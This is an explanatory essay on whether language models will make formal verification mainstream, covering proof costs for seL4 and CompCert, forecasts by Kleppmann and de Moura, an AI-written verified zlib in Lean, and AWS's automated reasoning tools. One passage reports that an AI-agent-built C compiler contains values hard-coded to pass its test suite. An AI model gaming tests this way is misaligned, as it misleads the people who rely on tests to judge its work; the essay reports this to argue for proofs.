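# Will language models make formal verification mainstream? What verification practitioners predict

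## What formal verification is and why it has been rare

Formal verification means proving that a program or design satisfies a specification in every case the specification covers. It belongs to formal methods, the family of mathematical techniques for specifying, modelling and checking software and hardware. Engineers check most software by testing instead. They run the program on a finite number of chosen inputs and look at the results, which leaves other inputs unchecked. Galois' *formal methods*, an introduction by a company that verifies cryptographic and defence software, compares verification to Pythagoras's theorem, which is established by proof rather than by measuring triangles one at a time.

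Researchers were using theorem provers on programs by the early 1970s, but half a century later the practice was still a specialism. Even in medical devices and aircraft, most engineers work without it, according to Hillel Wayne's *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* (2019). Although Wayne teaches design-modelling languages for a living, he expected code verification to remain a job for specialists. Martin Kleppmann, a distributed-systems researcher, disagrees in *Prediction* (2025). He thinks language models will soon make proofs so cheap that formal verification goes mainstream. Judging his forecast requires knowing what made proofs expensive, which a very small program can show.

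### A sorting function and its proof

For a function that sorts a list of numbers, the code is the implementation. The specification is a separate, precise statement of what the code must do. A natural first attempt at one is that the output must be in ascending order, meaning that no item is larger than any item after it.

This is not enough. A program that throws its input away and returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list holds no two items in the wrong order. The specification needs a second clause, that the output contain exactly the input's items. The University of Maryland's course notes *Sorting*, written for a verification language named Dafny, pin this down by counting. In plain notation, the whole specification is:

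```
for all positions i < j:   output[i] <= output[j]
for every number k:        count(k, output) = count(k, input)
```

The counting clause would not do by itself either, since a program that hands back its input unchanged satisfies it. With both clauses in place, only a real sorting function gets through. (A very slow one still would. Nothing here concerns speed or memory.)

The implementation is insertion sort, a textbook method. The function sets the first item of the list aside, sorts the rest the same way, then puts the item back just before the first one that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. Given 2, 3, 1, it sets the 2 aside, sorts the rest into 1, 3, and inserts the 2 between them. It leaves an empty list as it is.

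The proof has to cover lists of every length, so it proceeds by induction, showing that the claim holds for the empty list and that if it holds for lists of some length, it also holds for lists one item longer. Most of the work is proving a lemma, or helper theorem, that inserting an item x into an ordered list leaves the list ordered. If the list is empty, the result is x alone. If x is no larger than the first item y, x goes in front, and everything behind it is already in order. Otherwise y stays in front and x is inserted into the shorter list behind it. That shorter list remains ordered by the induction assumption, and y still belongs at the front because x and all the old items are at least as large as y. The rest is then easy, because the remainder of the list comes back in order and inserting the item that was set aside keeps it in order. The counting clause needs a similar proof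 that inserting x raises the count of x by one and changes no other count.

People reading such an argument on paper can miss mistakes. A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, takes the argument as text in a formal language and checks every step. The tool may be large, but only one small part, the proof checker or kernel, has to check the finished proof. Leo de Moura, who created Lean and now works at Amazon Web Services, told Ben Lorica in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026) that anyone relying on a Lean result has to trust only the kernel. Users can also export a Lean proof and run it through other checkers, two of which have their own correctness proofs. The check is therefore the same whether a professor, a student or a language model wrote the proof. The guarantee is still limited, because the specification may be wrong and a kernel can have bugs, as Lean's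 did. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses the problem of kernel bugs.

The wording of a specification also affects how hard the proof is. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a textbook chapter on proving programs correct in Rocq (formerly Coq), defines "sorted" in two equivalent ways, by comparing neighbours and by comparing any two positions, as in the notation above. The insertion lemma has a difficulty rating of three stars under the neighbour definition and five under the other.

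### Three kinds of tool

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides restricted kinds of logical formulas, such as those about integer arithmetic, without a human-written proof. Programmers seldom write these formulas themselves. They state in the code what must hold before and after a function runs, and a tool such as Dafny or Why3 turns the code and conditions into formulas for the solver. The tutorial *Why3* proves insertion sort this way. In the Maryland notes, the proof of the insertion lemma is empty because Dafny finds the induction on its own, but the theorem about the whole sort needs a human to add a line invoking the lemma. In Software Foundations, which uses a proof assistant, students have to write out the proof of the same lemma.

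As programs grow, people have to supply intermediate lemmas for SMT solvers, and the solvers cannot decide some properties at all. In the lecture slides *Verification and seL4*, Heiser (2021) credits SMT solvers with automatic proofs of full correctness for "simple systems". Microsoft's researchers released the solver Z3 around 2006 and used it on properties of the Windows kernel. They took the approach further with IronFleet, which produced 5,000 lines of verified Dafny code in 3.7 person-years. Wayne calculates this as four lines a day, which he considers slow.

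Proof assistants lift the restriction. A person can use one to prove nearly anything that mathematics can state, including claims about systems with infinitely many states, but the person has to find the proof, and it must account for how real computers behave. For example, addition is associative in mathematics but not in C++. If M is the largest integer the machine can hold, (−1 + M) + 1 gives M, but −1 + (M + 1) overflows and has no defined result. Before regrouping a sum in a proof about C++ code, a person must therefore show that no overflow occurs there. Wayne says the work requires knowledge of mathematics, computer science, the application's own field, the details of the program, and the proof assistant itself, which is a specialty of its own. Kleppmann estimates that a few hundred people worldwide can write such proofs, but calls the figure a wild guess.

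Model checking is a way to verify a design without writing a proof. An engineer writes a model of the design, often in TLA+, a language for concurrent and distributed systems, and states a property it should have, for example that the system logs every message. The model checker then explores the states the design can reach and, if it finds one that breaks the property, prints the steps that lead there. Engineers at Amazon Web Services used TLA+ to find critical bugs that took 35 steps to appear. Pamela Zave used Alloy, a related language, to discover that Chord, a well-known scheme for spreading data over many computers, was broken.

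Model checking is hard when a system has many states. Three processes of four steps each can interleave in 12!/(4!)³ = 34,650 ways, and if each process can start in any of five states, the total is about 4.3 million. A model checker can determine whether a queue works for ten messages, but allowing any number of messages creates infinitely many states, which engineers need case-by-case tricks to handle. Model checking also covers only the design, and the code that programmers write afterwards may not match it.

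Model checking is the least demanding kind of formal verification, and its users need no training in proof, yet very few people use it. Wayne reckons that every TLA+ expert in the world would fit in a large school bus. The difficulty of writing proofs cannot explain why there are so few. His explanation is social: programmers mistrust any artefact that is not code, and most believe that their diagrams and pseudocode are already enough. If he is right, automating proofs would not remove this obstacle.

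### What a proof has cost

The usual figures for the effort of verifying code come from seL4, a microkernel, which is a minimal operating-system core. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported what they believed to be the first proof that a complete, general-purpose operating-system kernel does what its specification requires, assuming that the compiler and the hardware work correctly. The microkernel had 8,700 lines of C. The proof, written in Isabelle, had about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C, and took about 20 person-years. At 220 working days a year, that is half a person-day per line of C. Designing, prototyping, documenting and coding the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years, so the proof took about nine times as much work as the program.

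The figure of half a person-day per line reflects the effort of a first proof. About 9 of the 20 person-years went into things that other projects could reuse: frameworks for reasoning about programming languages, proof tools, automation and libraries. The proof of seL4 itself took 11, or a little over a quarter of a person-day per line. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6, which is still a lot of work but less than a third of the original effort. The count of 200,000 lines of proof also includes libraries and machine-generated proofs; the two main stages of the argument account for 165,000 lines, or 19 per line of C. However, the proof left out 1,200 lines of boot code, according to the team's web page, Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, so the 200,000 lines cover 7,500 lines of C, which raises the ratio to 27.

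The first stage of the seL4 kernel's proof took 8 person-years, and 80% of that effort went into invariants, which are properties that hold in every state a system can reach. The team proved more than 150 of them. A typical one is that in a list whose items link both forwards and backwards, every back link points to the right neighbour. This is easy to state but laborious to prove, because the team had to show that no operation in the kernel breaks the property, including operations that don't use the list. To greatly reduce the effort such proofs take, language models would have to take over this work.

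Small local optimisations to the kernel took little work to re-verify. But when the developers added a feature to speed up calls between programs, which changed less than 5% of the code, it broke several existing invariants, and repairing the proof took about one person-year. The team found 144 defects in the C code during verification, after testing and student projects had found 16.

Klein and colleagues compare seL4's cost with an industry rule of thumb for certifying high-security software, $10,000 per line, which would come to $87 million for seL4. The team's web page puts the same rule at $1,000 per line, for a total of $8.7 million. Because the two figures differ tenfold, the rule is not a reliable guide to whether seL4 was expensive. The comparison hardly matters for ordinary software, because its makers pay for neither certification nor proof; as Kleppmann puts it, the bugs cost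 less than the proofs would.

CompCert, the other standard success, took less effort. It is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program prescribes. Xavier Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009) reports 42,000 lines of Coq and about 3 person-years of work. The correctness proof made up 76% of the lines and the compiler's own algorithms 14%, so each line of compiler needed between five and six lines of proof, far fewer than seL4. One reason is that Leroy wrote the compiler in the proof assistant's own language, so he did not have to connect C code to its logical description. By 2018, the development had grown to roughly 100,000 lines and 6 person-years, according to Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*. CompCert was first released publicly in March 2008, but according to its website, makers of critical avionics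 software could not claim certification credit for using it until March 2026, in a computer for the ATR 42 and 72 aircraft.

CompCert also had the advantage of a one-sentence specification, that the compiler never miscompiles. Most software, such as an online shop, has no specification that short.

These are all costs of human labour, and they no longer describe what is possible. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a system that combines language models with Isabelle's own automation and proves up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts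 the output at 180 million lines, 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. The two lengths are not directly comparable, because a security property can be much narrower than the full behaviour that the seL4 team proved, but nobody could have paid people to write that many lines.

### What "mainstream" could mean

Suppose proofs do become cheap. People who predict that verification will then go mainstream may have quite different futures in mind.

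One is that most developers write specifications, as most now write tests. This requires the most from people. Wayne treats specification as a skill that programmers have to learn, like coding, because they think of requirements in human terms and have to restate them in mathematical ones.

Verification could also spread through shared infrastructure. Specialists, or their machines, would verify the operating-system kernels, compilers and common libraries that everyone else builds on. Examples include seL4, CompCert and Anthropic's 123 libraries. Most programmers could then benefit without changing how they work or reading a specification. Galois recommends a similar division within a single product. In an airliner, for example, it would prove the flight controls correct and use lighter methods for the entertainment system, because proving everything in a large system would be untenable.

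The checking could also run unseen inside ordinary tools, and some of it already does. Galois counts the programming language Rust as an example of formal methods because it uses them internally to prove that code is memory-safe, meaning that it never reads or writes memory it should not. Rust's designers fixed this property in advance, so the programmer writes no specification for it and sees only an error message when the check fails. But such a tool proves only the properties its designers chose. A memory-safety check, for example, would not catch a sorting function that always returns an empty list.

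Kleppmann and de Moura expect people to specify software while machines write both the code and its proof. Amazon's automated-reasoning staff are building checks into cloud services and AI agents, where customers may never notice them. Galois, which has sold verification to governments and companies for years, expects proofs to become easy to produce but good specifications to stay scarce. Some distributed-systems engineers care less about proved code than about having language models write TLA+ models that expose design mistakes. Wayne asks whether ordinary teams would bother with verification, however little effort it took. AI-safety researchers who propose guaranteed-safe AI have the largest hopes. Under their proposal, an AI system's output takes effect only after a verifier has shown, against a formal model of the world, that it meets a safety specification.

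## The forecast that verified code will become the norm

As an engineer at LinkedIn, Kleppmann never used formal proof because it took too long. He began writing proofs in Isabelle only after moving to a university, where he could spend months on one algorithm. In December 2025 he predicted that proof would soon be practical for everyone else too. He gave three reasons: proofs will soon take far less work, AI-written code needs them because people cannot review it all, and a proof checker catches the nonsense that language models produce.

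### Kleppmann's case

Kleppmann attaches a timeframe to his claim about cost. When he wrote, a specialist still had to guide the model through a proof, but he found it easy to imagine the process becoming "fully automated in the next few years". He is vaguer about verification as a whole, which he thinks is likely to go mainstream "in the foreseeable future". He names no year and does not define "mainstream", so this broader forecast is hard to score. It could also fail even if machines learn to write every proof, because few people might ask for any.

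In most software, Kleppmann argues, bugs have so far been cheaper to live with than to rule out by proof. To see what language models could change, it helps to split the cost of verification into parts:

```
verify when   B > S + P + U

B = expected cost of the bugs that the proof would avoid
S = cost of writing the specification and checking that it is the right one
P = cost of the proof
U = cost of upkeep, as the program changes and the proof has to follow
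```

For seL4, writing the proof (P) took about nine times as much effort as building the kernel, and updating it (U) took about a person-year for a change to less than 5% of the code. Kleppmann expects language models to bring P down to almost nothing. They should reduce U as well, since repairing a proof is much the same work as writing one. In *Creator of Lean*, an interview The Peterman Post published in August 2026, de Moura said he had just asked a model to rewrite some proofs in Lean's libraries. Someone else had written them and he did not know what they were about, but the model's new proofs worked. This is one anecdote from Lean's own designer, but it concerns upkeep, which engineers with fast-changing code have most reason to fear.

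S, the specification term, is harder to get rid of. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move to making sure that the properties someone proved are the ones people cared about. He is not very worried, because writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand, and AI agents could help translate between formal and ordinary language. He accepts that the translation may lose subtleties but calls the risk manageable. But the comparison with handwritten proofs matters less once nobody writes proofs by hand. The inequality is then roughly B > S + U, so a specification has to be cheap compared with the bugs, and bugs in a great deal of software are not expensive.

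Kleppmann mentions in passing a further complication in B, which is that users bear much of the cost of bugs, and the developer who decides whether to verify may count only the developer's own share. He says this hardly mattered at the old prices, because verification would have been too expensive even for a developer who paid for every bug. At the new prices it could matter a lot. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program's avoidable bugs would cost $100,000 in total, of which $30,000 falls on the developer. The specification costs $20,000, upkeep $15,000 and the proof $500,000, so verification costs $535,000, far more than the bugs. If the proof becomes free, verification costs $35,000. That is much less than the bugs would cost the developer and users together, but more than the developer's own $30,000 share, so the developer still declines. A law making the developer liable for the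 damage might change that decision.

In a short newsletter version of *AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, Kleppmann points out that a programmer who generates code with AI and then carefully reviews it by hand does not save much time overall. If a proof makes that review unnecessary, verification saves those hours as well as avoiding bugs. He would not even look at the generated code, just as programmers do not look at the machine code a compiler produces.

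This is a good argument for checking code automatically, but it does not show that the check has to be a proof, since tests are automatic too. In spring 2026, Kleppmann himself called a large set of tests a very good starting point. He said that proof has the advantage when a single bug can do serious harm, such as by creating a security hole or corrupting data. He was also more cautious about the forecast than in the essay, saying that verification "could become more important" and that he hoped models would make it accessible to people who had found it too hard.

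The case for proof over tests is stronger when the code is written by an AI system trying to pass those tests. De Moura's example is a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic built with parallel AI agents in two weeks for under $20,000. It can compile large real programs, but according to de Moura's essay *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (February 2026), it also contains values hard-coded to satisfy its test suite. He argues that a strong enough system can overfit any fixed set of tests, whereas a proof covers all inputs and so can't be overfitted. A proof does cover all inputs, but a program can still meet a weak specification without doing what was intended. For example, if the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

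Kleppmann's remaining premise is that hallucination, where a language model makes things up, does little harm in proofs. A model proposes a proof, the checker rejects it if any step is invalid, and the model tries again. Nobody has to read any of the proofs, even the successful one. Kleppmann considers it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past a checker. That was slightly too strong, at least for Lean. In July 2026 its developers repaired a flaw that, according to Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference*, let some invalid proofs bypass the type checker. The broader point still holds, because such flaws are rare and a second, independent checker catches most of them.

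The checker cannot guarantee that the loop will end. If the program has a bug, or the statement is false for some other reason, no valid proof exists and every attempt will fail. People have the same trouble. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes its author working on proofs for hours before realising that the goal was false. When a search for a proof fails, someone, or some other program, therefore has to find out whether the code, the specification or the prover is at fault.

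Kleppmann suspects that once the technology works, the last obstacle will be cultural, because people will have to realise that formal methods have become practical. This is a milder problem than the one Wayne described, which was that engineers do not think they need formal methods. Engineers who only have an outdated idea of the effort involved would change their minds if they learned how much it had fallen.

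### De Moura's plan to rebuild the foundations

In his February essay, two months after Kleppmann's, de Moura starts from nearly the same premises but offers something closer to a plan. He notes that Google and Microsoft report that AI writes 25–30% of their new code, and argues that people stop reading generated code carefully when it is good enough most of the time. Human review was never that reliable. Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL encryption library that exposed the private communications of millions of users, survived two years of it. He agrees with Kleppmann that cost was the obstacle to verification and that AI removes it.

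His plan has two phases. In the first, people and AI systems use Lean to verify existing code. In the second, they rebuild the software that everything else depends on, writing it in Lean with proofs from the beginning. His list starts with cryptography, because everything else relies on it, followed by core libraries for data structures, algorithms and compression. Next come storage engines such as SQLite, the small database in every smartphone and browser, then the parsers and protocol implementations that handle every message, and finally the compilers and runtimes that build and run the rest.

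He says the proofs for SQLite would establish that a crash during a write could not corrupt the database, and that a program reading the data while another writes to it would never see a half-finished transaction. Testing tools already find many bugs of both kinds, but they try only some of the moments when a crash could happen, and a proof would cover them all.

In de Moura's forecast, most programmers would choose components that somebody else built and that come with a proof, much as they now choose open-source libraries. This is less demanding than a forecast in which every team verifies its own product. He also expects engineers to spend more of their time writing specifications while AI writes the code. To make this easier, he suggests using a slow program that is obviously correct as the specification for a fast one. The insertion sort of the previous section is too slow for long lists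 but easy to understand, so a programmer could give it to a model, ask for a much faster sorting function, and demand a proof that the two always return the same result. Nobody would have to write a formula about order or counting. The method needs a simple program that already does the right thing, which is easier to find or write for sorting than for something like a hospital's booking system.

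De Moura gives no date for the rebuilding, though his essay treats it as certain. When The Peterman Post asked him how cheaper proofs would change software in three to five years, he said that the change would be dramatic, that costs would fall, and that languages like Lean and Rocq would become more mainstream. He pointed out that the big AI laboratories had only recently started to train models for formal verification. He no longer writes unit tests himself. He writes properties instead, and AI proves most of them. But he is the person best placed to work this way, so his experience is little guide to how soon others will.

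De Moura also leads development of Lean, the tool he recommends, as chief architect of the non-profit Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO). He is a senior principal applied scientist at Amazon Web Services, and in July 2026 Amazon's automated-reasoning group announced the largest donation in Lean FRO's history. When The Peterman Post asked him to compare Lean with its competitors, he said he was "completely biased". In the essay he adds that if something better than Lean comes along, the mission will still have succeeded. His forecast and his recommendation therefore deserve separate treatment, because verified software could become the norm on another platform, or on several.

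### Why he thinks the platform matters

According to de Moura's essay, the barrier to verified software is now the readiness of the platform AI works on, no longer AI's ability. His first requirement is trust, so the platform needs a kernel of a few thousand lines, small enough for a person to audit, and independent versions in other languages to cross-check it. The company that supplies the AI should not also supply the verifier, because it would be checking its own work. For the same reason, he wants the platform to be open source and not controlled by any single vendor.

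He also wants the platform to make proofs easier to produce. Code and proofs should be in one language, so that nobody has to trust a translation between them. The platform should come with a large library of mathematics already proved, and it should let users and AI systems add their own proof tools. Above all, he wants it to return detailed feedback at every step.

The insertion lemma shows what this feedback looks like. A person or a model starts with the goal of proving that inserting x into an ordered list leaves the list ordered. They then enter a command, called a tactic, that splits the proof into one case for the empty list and one for the non-empty list. Lean shows a new goal for each case, along with the facts available for proving it. Another tactic finishes the empty case, and Lean shows what is left. If the next step fails, the model can see the exact statement it failed on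 and try something else there without changing the part that already works.

An SMT solver tries to solve the whole problem at once. People like it because it may prove the statement immediately, but otherwise it often runs out of time without showing what was missing. De Moura, who started the solver Z3 at Microsoft, told The Peterman Post that its users were happy while their problems were simple. With harder ones, they came back to ask why Z3 could not find a proof they already knew. Solver proofs also break for trivial reasons. Swapping the two halves of "A and B", which doesn't change the meaning, can be enough to make a proof fail. A colleague of de Moura's at Amazon named this problem "proof instability". The engineer at ImperialViolet reports much the same of F*, a language that relies on a solver, whose regular users have to develop an intuition for what the solver will accept.

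Still, de Moura overstates when he writes that a pass/fail solver leaves an AI with "nothing to learn from". When a statement is false, a solver can often return a counterexample, concrete inputs that make it false, and he mentions this in the interview as one of Z3's uses. For a model repairing a buggy program, a counterexample may be more useful than a list of open goals. His objection is strongest when the statement is true but the solver fails to prove it.

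Solver-based tools are good at turning a program and its specification into statements to prove, but Lean has had trouble with this step. In slides from June 2026, Lean FRO concedes that it "has not scaled so far" in proof assistants, Lean included. With Lean's usual framework, the time the step takes grows faster than the length of the program, and Lean FRO warns that verifying something as large as the messaging app Signal would be "too slow and painful". The organisation has written a new framework, SymM, to fix this. Velvet, a Lean-based verifier in the style of Dafny, used to run about three times slower than Dafny, but in preliminary results after moving to SymM it was faster on 24 of 27 benchmarks. The two approaches are also converging. Lean FRO's main new automation, a tactic named grind, takes its design from modern SMT solvers but produces proofs that the kernel can check, which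 is what de Moura really demands of automation.

### The zlib experiment

The essay's main evidence is an experiment by Kim Morrison, a research software engineer at the Lean FRO. Morrison asked Claude, a general-purpose model with no special training in theorem proving, to convert zlib to Lean. Zlib is a widely used C library for compressing data. Its core method, DEFLATE, replaces repeated passages with references to earlier ones and gives the most common symbols the shortest codes.

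De Moura describes four steps. Claude first wrote a readable version of the zlib format, including DEFLATE, in Lean. It then ran that version against the original library's test suite, which it passed. Next, it stated the important properties as theorems and proved them. The last step, unfinished in February, was to write a faster version and prove it equivalent to the verified one. De Moura says the work took minimal human guidance. In the later interview, he says the prompt was very complicated and the work took a week.

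In plain notation, the main theorem is:

```
for every input and every compression level:
if   size(input) < 1,073,741,824 bytes
then decompress(compress(input, level)) succeeds and returns input
```

Decompression will return whatever data a user compresses, unchanged. Tests could check this for only a sample of inputs, because there are more possible inputs than anyone could try.

The limit of one gibibyte comes from the proof, not from compression itself. Lean requires a guarantee that a function will finish, and a common way to provide one is to give the function a counter, or "fuel", that goes down at each step and stops the function at zero. A proof about such a function must then show that the fuel never runs out too early. Claude chose a limit on the input size that was enough to complete the proof. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the need for a limit.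 It was still in the slides for a talk he gave on 8 May (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*). By June it was gone, and the version in Lean FRO's slides lets the caller choose a maximum output size and guarantees the round trip for any input that fits within it. This is an improvement because a program that decompresses files from strangers needs such a maximum anyway, to stop a tiny file from expanding until it fills the memory.

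On its own, the theorem does not establish that the output is smaller than the input, that it is in the zlib format, or that other people's decompressors can read it. A "compressor" and "decompressor" that both return their input unchanged would satisfy it. The evidence for compatibility is the test suite. De Moura writes that passing it confirmed "behavioral equivalence" with the original, but he also says that tests give confidence and only proofs give guarantees. *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard* points out that the standard does not settle every case, so full agreement with every other decompressor may not be well defined.

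The round-trip theorem is also limited to what the decompressor does with the output of its own compressor. In daily use, a decompressor receives files from other programs, some of them damaged or malicious. A researcher later tested the library with many such files and found faults only outside the proved code, as he reports in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The theorem is about the new Lean program, so the C library that everyone uses is no more verified than before.

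In his doctoral thesis, Senjak (2018) had already written a DEFLATE compressor in Coq and proved it to be the inverse of his decompressor, to his knowledge for the first time. He did it by hand, and had to work around problems with memory use and running time. In Morrison's experiment, a general-purpose model did in about a week what had been a main result of a doctorate. That speed is better evidence for Kleppmann's premise about cost than a new theorem would have been.

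Progress since then has been uneven. In March 2026 the library's public page, kim-em's *lean-zip* (kim-em is Morrison's account), still described it mainly as a way to call the C libraries from Lean, and users had to install those libraries to build it. By May Morrison had moved the part that handles Zstandard, a newer and faster format, into a separate project. According to kim-em's *lean-zstd*, that project has a decompressor in pure Lean with correctness proofs, but still uses the C code for compression. In the August interview, de Moura described optimisation of the zlib version as work in progress. The proof that a fast version is equivalent to the verified one, which would matter most to anyone thinking of replacing the C library, had not yet been completed.

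At least one outsider, the engineer who writes ImperialViolet, tried something similar. He knew from experience how hard proofs used to be, and in July 2026 he built a Zstandard decompressor in Lean, partly to see how much models had changed that. One part builds a table that the decompressor uses to turn bits back into symbols. He wanted proofs that the table always has the right size, that each symbol gets its correct share of the entries, that no entry leads outside the table, and that for each symbol in use exactly one of its entries leads to any given next position. Fast decompressors rely on facts like these, which programmers using ordinary languages state in comments. Several models could prove all four properties in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of the quota of a $20-a-month subscription.

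He was impressed, and expects this ability to be standard within a year. But the models had to change some of his code to make it easier to prove, and the decompressor was ten times slower than the usual one. When he asked them to prove optimised machine instructions equivalent to Lean functions, they succeeded with tiny functions but not with larger ones. He also wonders whether the effort of proof might grow too quickly with the size of a system for even good models to handle.

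The main doubt about de Moura's inference from zlib is likewise that success with one easy target does not show that AI's ability has stopped being the barrier for hard ones. He concedes that zlib is sequential, has a clean written standard, and is simpler than a database or a distributed system. In the same essay he asks whether AI could prove Anthropic's C compiler correct, and answers "Not yet".

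By December 2026 his first phase was well under way. Microsoft is rewriting SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, in Rust and verifying the result in Lean, using a tool named Aeneas to translate the Rust code. According to the Lean FRO, the engineers did not have to write the Rust in a special style. One of them, Son Ho, says his team now verifies code faster than it can write it. Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO have begun a joint project, Signal Shot, to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust implementation. Anthropic's proofs about 123 existing libraries also fit the first phase, though they cover only security properties.

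The rebuilding phase has barely started. Its clearest example is Hex, a family of algebra libraries for which people at the Lean FRO write the specifications and AI agents write the programs and proofs. In its roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027, the Lean FRO describes the results as competitive with the best unverified libraries. But algebra has unusually clear specifications, and the roadmap includes nothing like a verified SQLite. The goals for those six months include "the building blocks" that outside teams need to verify real software in Lean. If de Moura is right that the platform is now the bottleneck, it still was at the end of 2026. The Lean FRO has also stopped making yearly plans because its field changes too quickly, which may best explain why de Moura's forecast has no date.

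### Whether verified parts make a verified whole

People who know formal methods immediately objected to the essay's claim about combining verified components. Most bugs today, de Moura writes, arise where components meet, because two programs that pass their own tests may still fail together. He thinks that if each component carries a proof against a shared specification, the combination is "guaranteed correct by construction", so engineers can verify each piece separately and know that the whole is sound. The advantage over testing should then grow with the size of the system.

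In a thread about the essay on the programmers' forum Lobsters, one commenter called this a mistake so basic that he suspected an AI had written the passage. Two proven components can each satisfy their own properties and still interact in a way that violates a property of the whole system. The commenter described this as one of the most common ways verified code fails in production, and referred to examples by Pamela Zave, who found the flaws in Chord.

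In a hypothetical example, Alice goes on holiday and forwards her mail to Bob, who is also on holiday and forwards his to Alice. Each forwarding program has a correct proof that it passes on every message it receives. A message to Alice therefore goes to Bob, returns to Alice, and keeps circling forever without anyone reading it.

Stating what each program expects of the other does not help. Suppose Alice's program forwards every message to Bob's, and Bob's forwards every message to Alice's. Alice's program comes with a proof that every message it receives will reach a reader, provided that every message Bob's program receives does. Bob's program comes with the matching proof about Alice's. Both proofs are valid, but each assumes the other's conclusion, and no message ever reaches a reader.

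De Moura's defenders can point to the words "shared specification", and another commenter in the thread wondered whether he meant a global specification to which every component refers. On that reading, the claim can be made true. The specification could require each message to carry a counter, and each forwarding program to reduce the counter by one or, if it is at zero, return the message to its sender. Induction then shows that every message is eventually read or returned. A message with a counter of zero goes back to its sender. If every message with a counter of n is eventually read or returned, so is every message with a counter of n + 1, because forwarding it reduces the counter to n. Engineers can again verify the two programs separately, even in different companies, and every message reaches somebody.

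But somebody had to foresee the loop, invent the counter, and prove that the local rules together guarantee the global property. None of that follows from the proofs of the parts. In terms of the inequality, composition moves the work of integration from testing into S. A mistake there is a missing requirement, which a proof checker will not detect.

This hurts de Moura's plan more for some components than for others. If a program calls a verified sorting function, the program's proof can rely on what the function requires and returns, without examining its code. Compression, parsing and most of cryptography largely work this way, and for them his claim is close to right. It is weaker for properties that belong to no single component, such as total memory use. Two programs that each provably stay under 600 megabytes may not fit together on a machine with 1,000, unless the shared specification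 divides the memory between them in advance. Databases and network protocols, which are also on his list, have many such properties.

For protocols, the alternative is to prove the global property directly. De Moura reports that Ilya Sergey's group at the National University of Singapore has built a tool for this, called Veil, on top of Lean. Veil produces a full proof when a property holds and, like a model checker, returns a sequence of steps that breaks the property when it fails. The group used Veil to prove that any number of computers running Rabia, a protocol for agreeing on a common decision, never decide differently. In doing so, they found an inconsistency in an earlier formal verification of Rabia that the two separate tools used there had missed.

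## Amazon Web Services: checking built into cloud tools and AI agents

De Moura wants to rebuild software on verified foundations, while Byron Cook, his colleague at Amazon Web Services (AWS), expects many people to encounter proofs through cloud services they already rent. Cook founded AWS's automated-reasoning group about a decade ago. Before that, he built a tool that proves programs finish instead of running forever, a problem that no tool can solve for every program. He worked around this by focusing on narrow kinds of program, such as Windows device drivers, and accepting that the tool would sometimes find no answer. He is just as selective about language models, which he expects to transform some kinds of verification and barely affect others. AWS sells most of the tools he describes, so his account of why people need them is partly a sales pitch.

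### Where solvers were already enough

An access policy states who may do what with which data. A company might let its staff read every file in a store, let a partner read one folder, and block requests from outside certain networks. It is hard to tell from reading such rules whether their combination lets a stranger in, and testing tries only some of the possible requests. AWS's tool Zelkova turns the rules into a logical formula, and a solver looks for any outside request they would allow. If the solver proves there is none, the result covers every possible outside request. A related tool, Tiros, works out whether one machine on a network can reach another, without sending any data. Customers use both through ordinary AWS products. According to Amazon Science's *A decade of mathematical certainty*, the group's services handle billions of queries a day.

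In the Amazon Science essay *Three challenges in machine-based reasoning*, Cook explains why the solvers' task is hard. If a set of rules and a question about them fit into 500 bits, about as much as a short text message, there are 2^500 combinations to consider. That is more than all the world's computers could have checked one by one since the beginning of time. Solvers often finish quickly anyway because they can rule out huge groups of combinations at once.

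Cook told Software Engineering Daily in 2026 that "No LLM will ever beat" the solvers at this work. Language models now call the solvers instead of doing the work themselves. A model might one day design a faster solver, but customers would still rely on the solver for the guarantee.

Programs with loops are different. Take one that adds up a list:

```
total = 0
i = 0
while i < length(list):
    total = total + list[i]
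    i = i + 1
```

To prove that it works for lists of any length, someone has to find an invariant, which here is that `total` equals the sum of the first `i` items. This is true at the start, when both are zero, and each pass through the loop keeps it true. When the loop stops, `i` equals the length of the list, so `total` is the sum of the whole list. A solver can check these three steps easily once it has the invariant. Finding the invariant is harder because there is no finite set of candidates to search. Cook says the older methods for finding one were brittle.

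Cook now asks the model to write the invariant along with the code, and says "it does a pretty good job". He expects similar help with concurrent programs, where each part needs a statement of what it can rely on the others to do. A wrong suggestion does little harm, since the check will fail. If this works at scale, it removes much of the effort that proofs used to take, because invariants took up most of the first stage of the seL4 proof. But Cook gives no success rate, and an invariant for a short loop is far easier to find than one that every operation in a kernel must preserve.

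### A thousandfold gain for five people

Cook says AWS used to have five people who could operate theorem provers. They knew the tools, had read the proofs, and worked at a terminal to find each next step. Now they let AI agents search for proofs and run thousands of these jobs at once. He puts their productivity gain at "1000X" and sees no limit to it.

The figure seems to count how much proof search a few experts can oversee. Cook does not say how he measured it, which finished projects it covers or what the computing cost. The figure also leaves out work that he describes in the same interview as a bigger problem than the speed of the tools. Before a proof can begin, someone has to state the property precisely and decide what to assume, such as the correctness of the compiler and the processor. Few people can do this, though Cook says AI is making it much easier too.

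This limits how much a thousandfold gain in proof search can speed up a project. Suppose an expert used to spend 80 days on a proof and 20 on the specification and assumptions. If the proof becomes a thousand times faster, it takes about 40 minutes, but the project still takes 20 days, which makes it five times faster overall.

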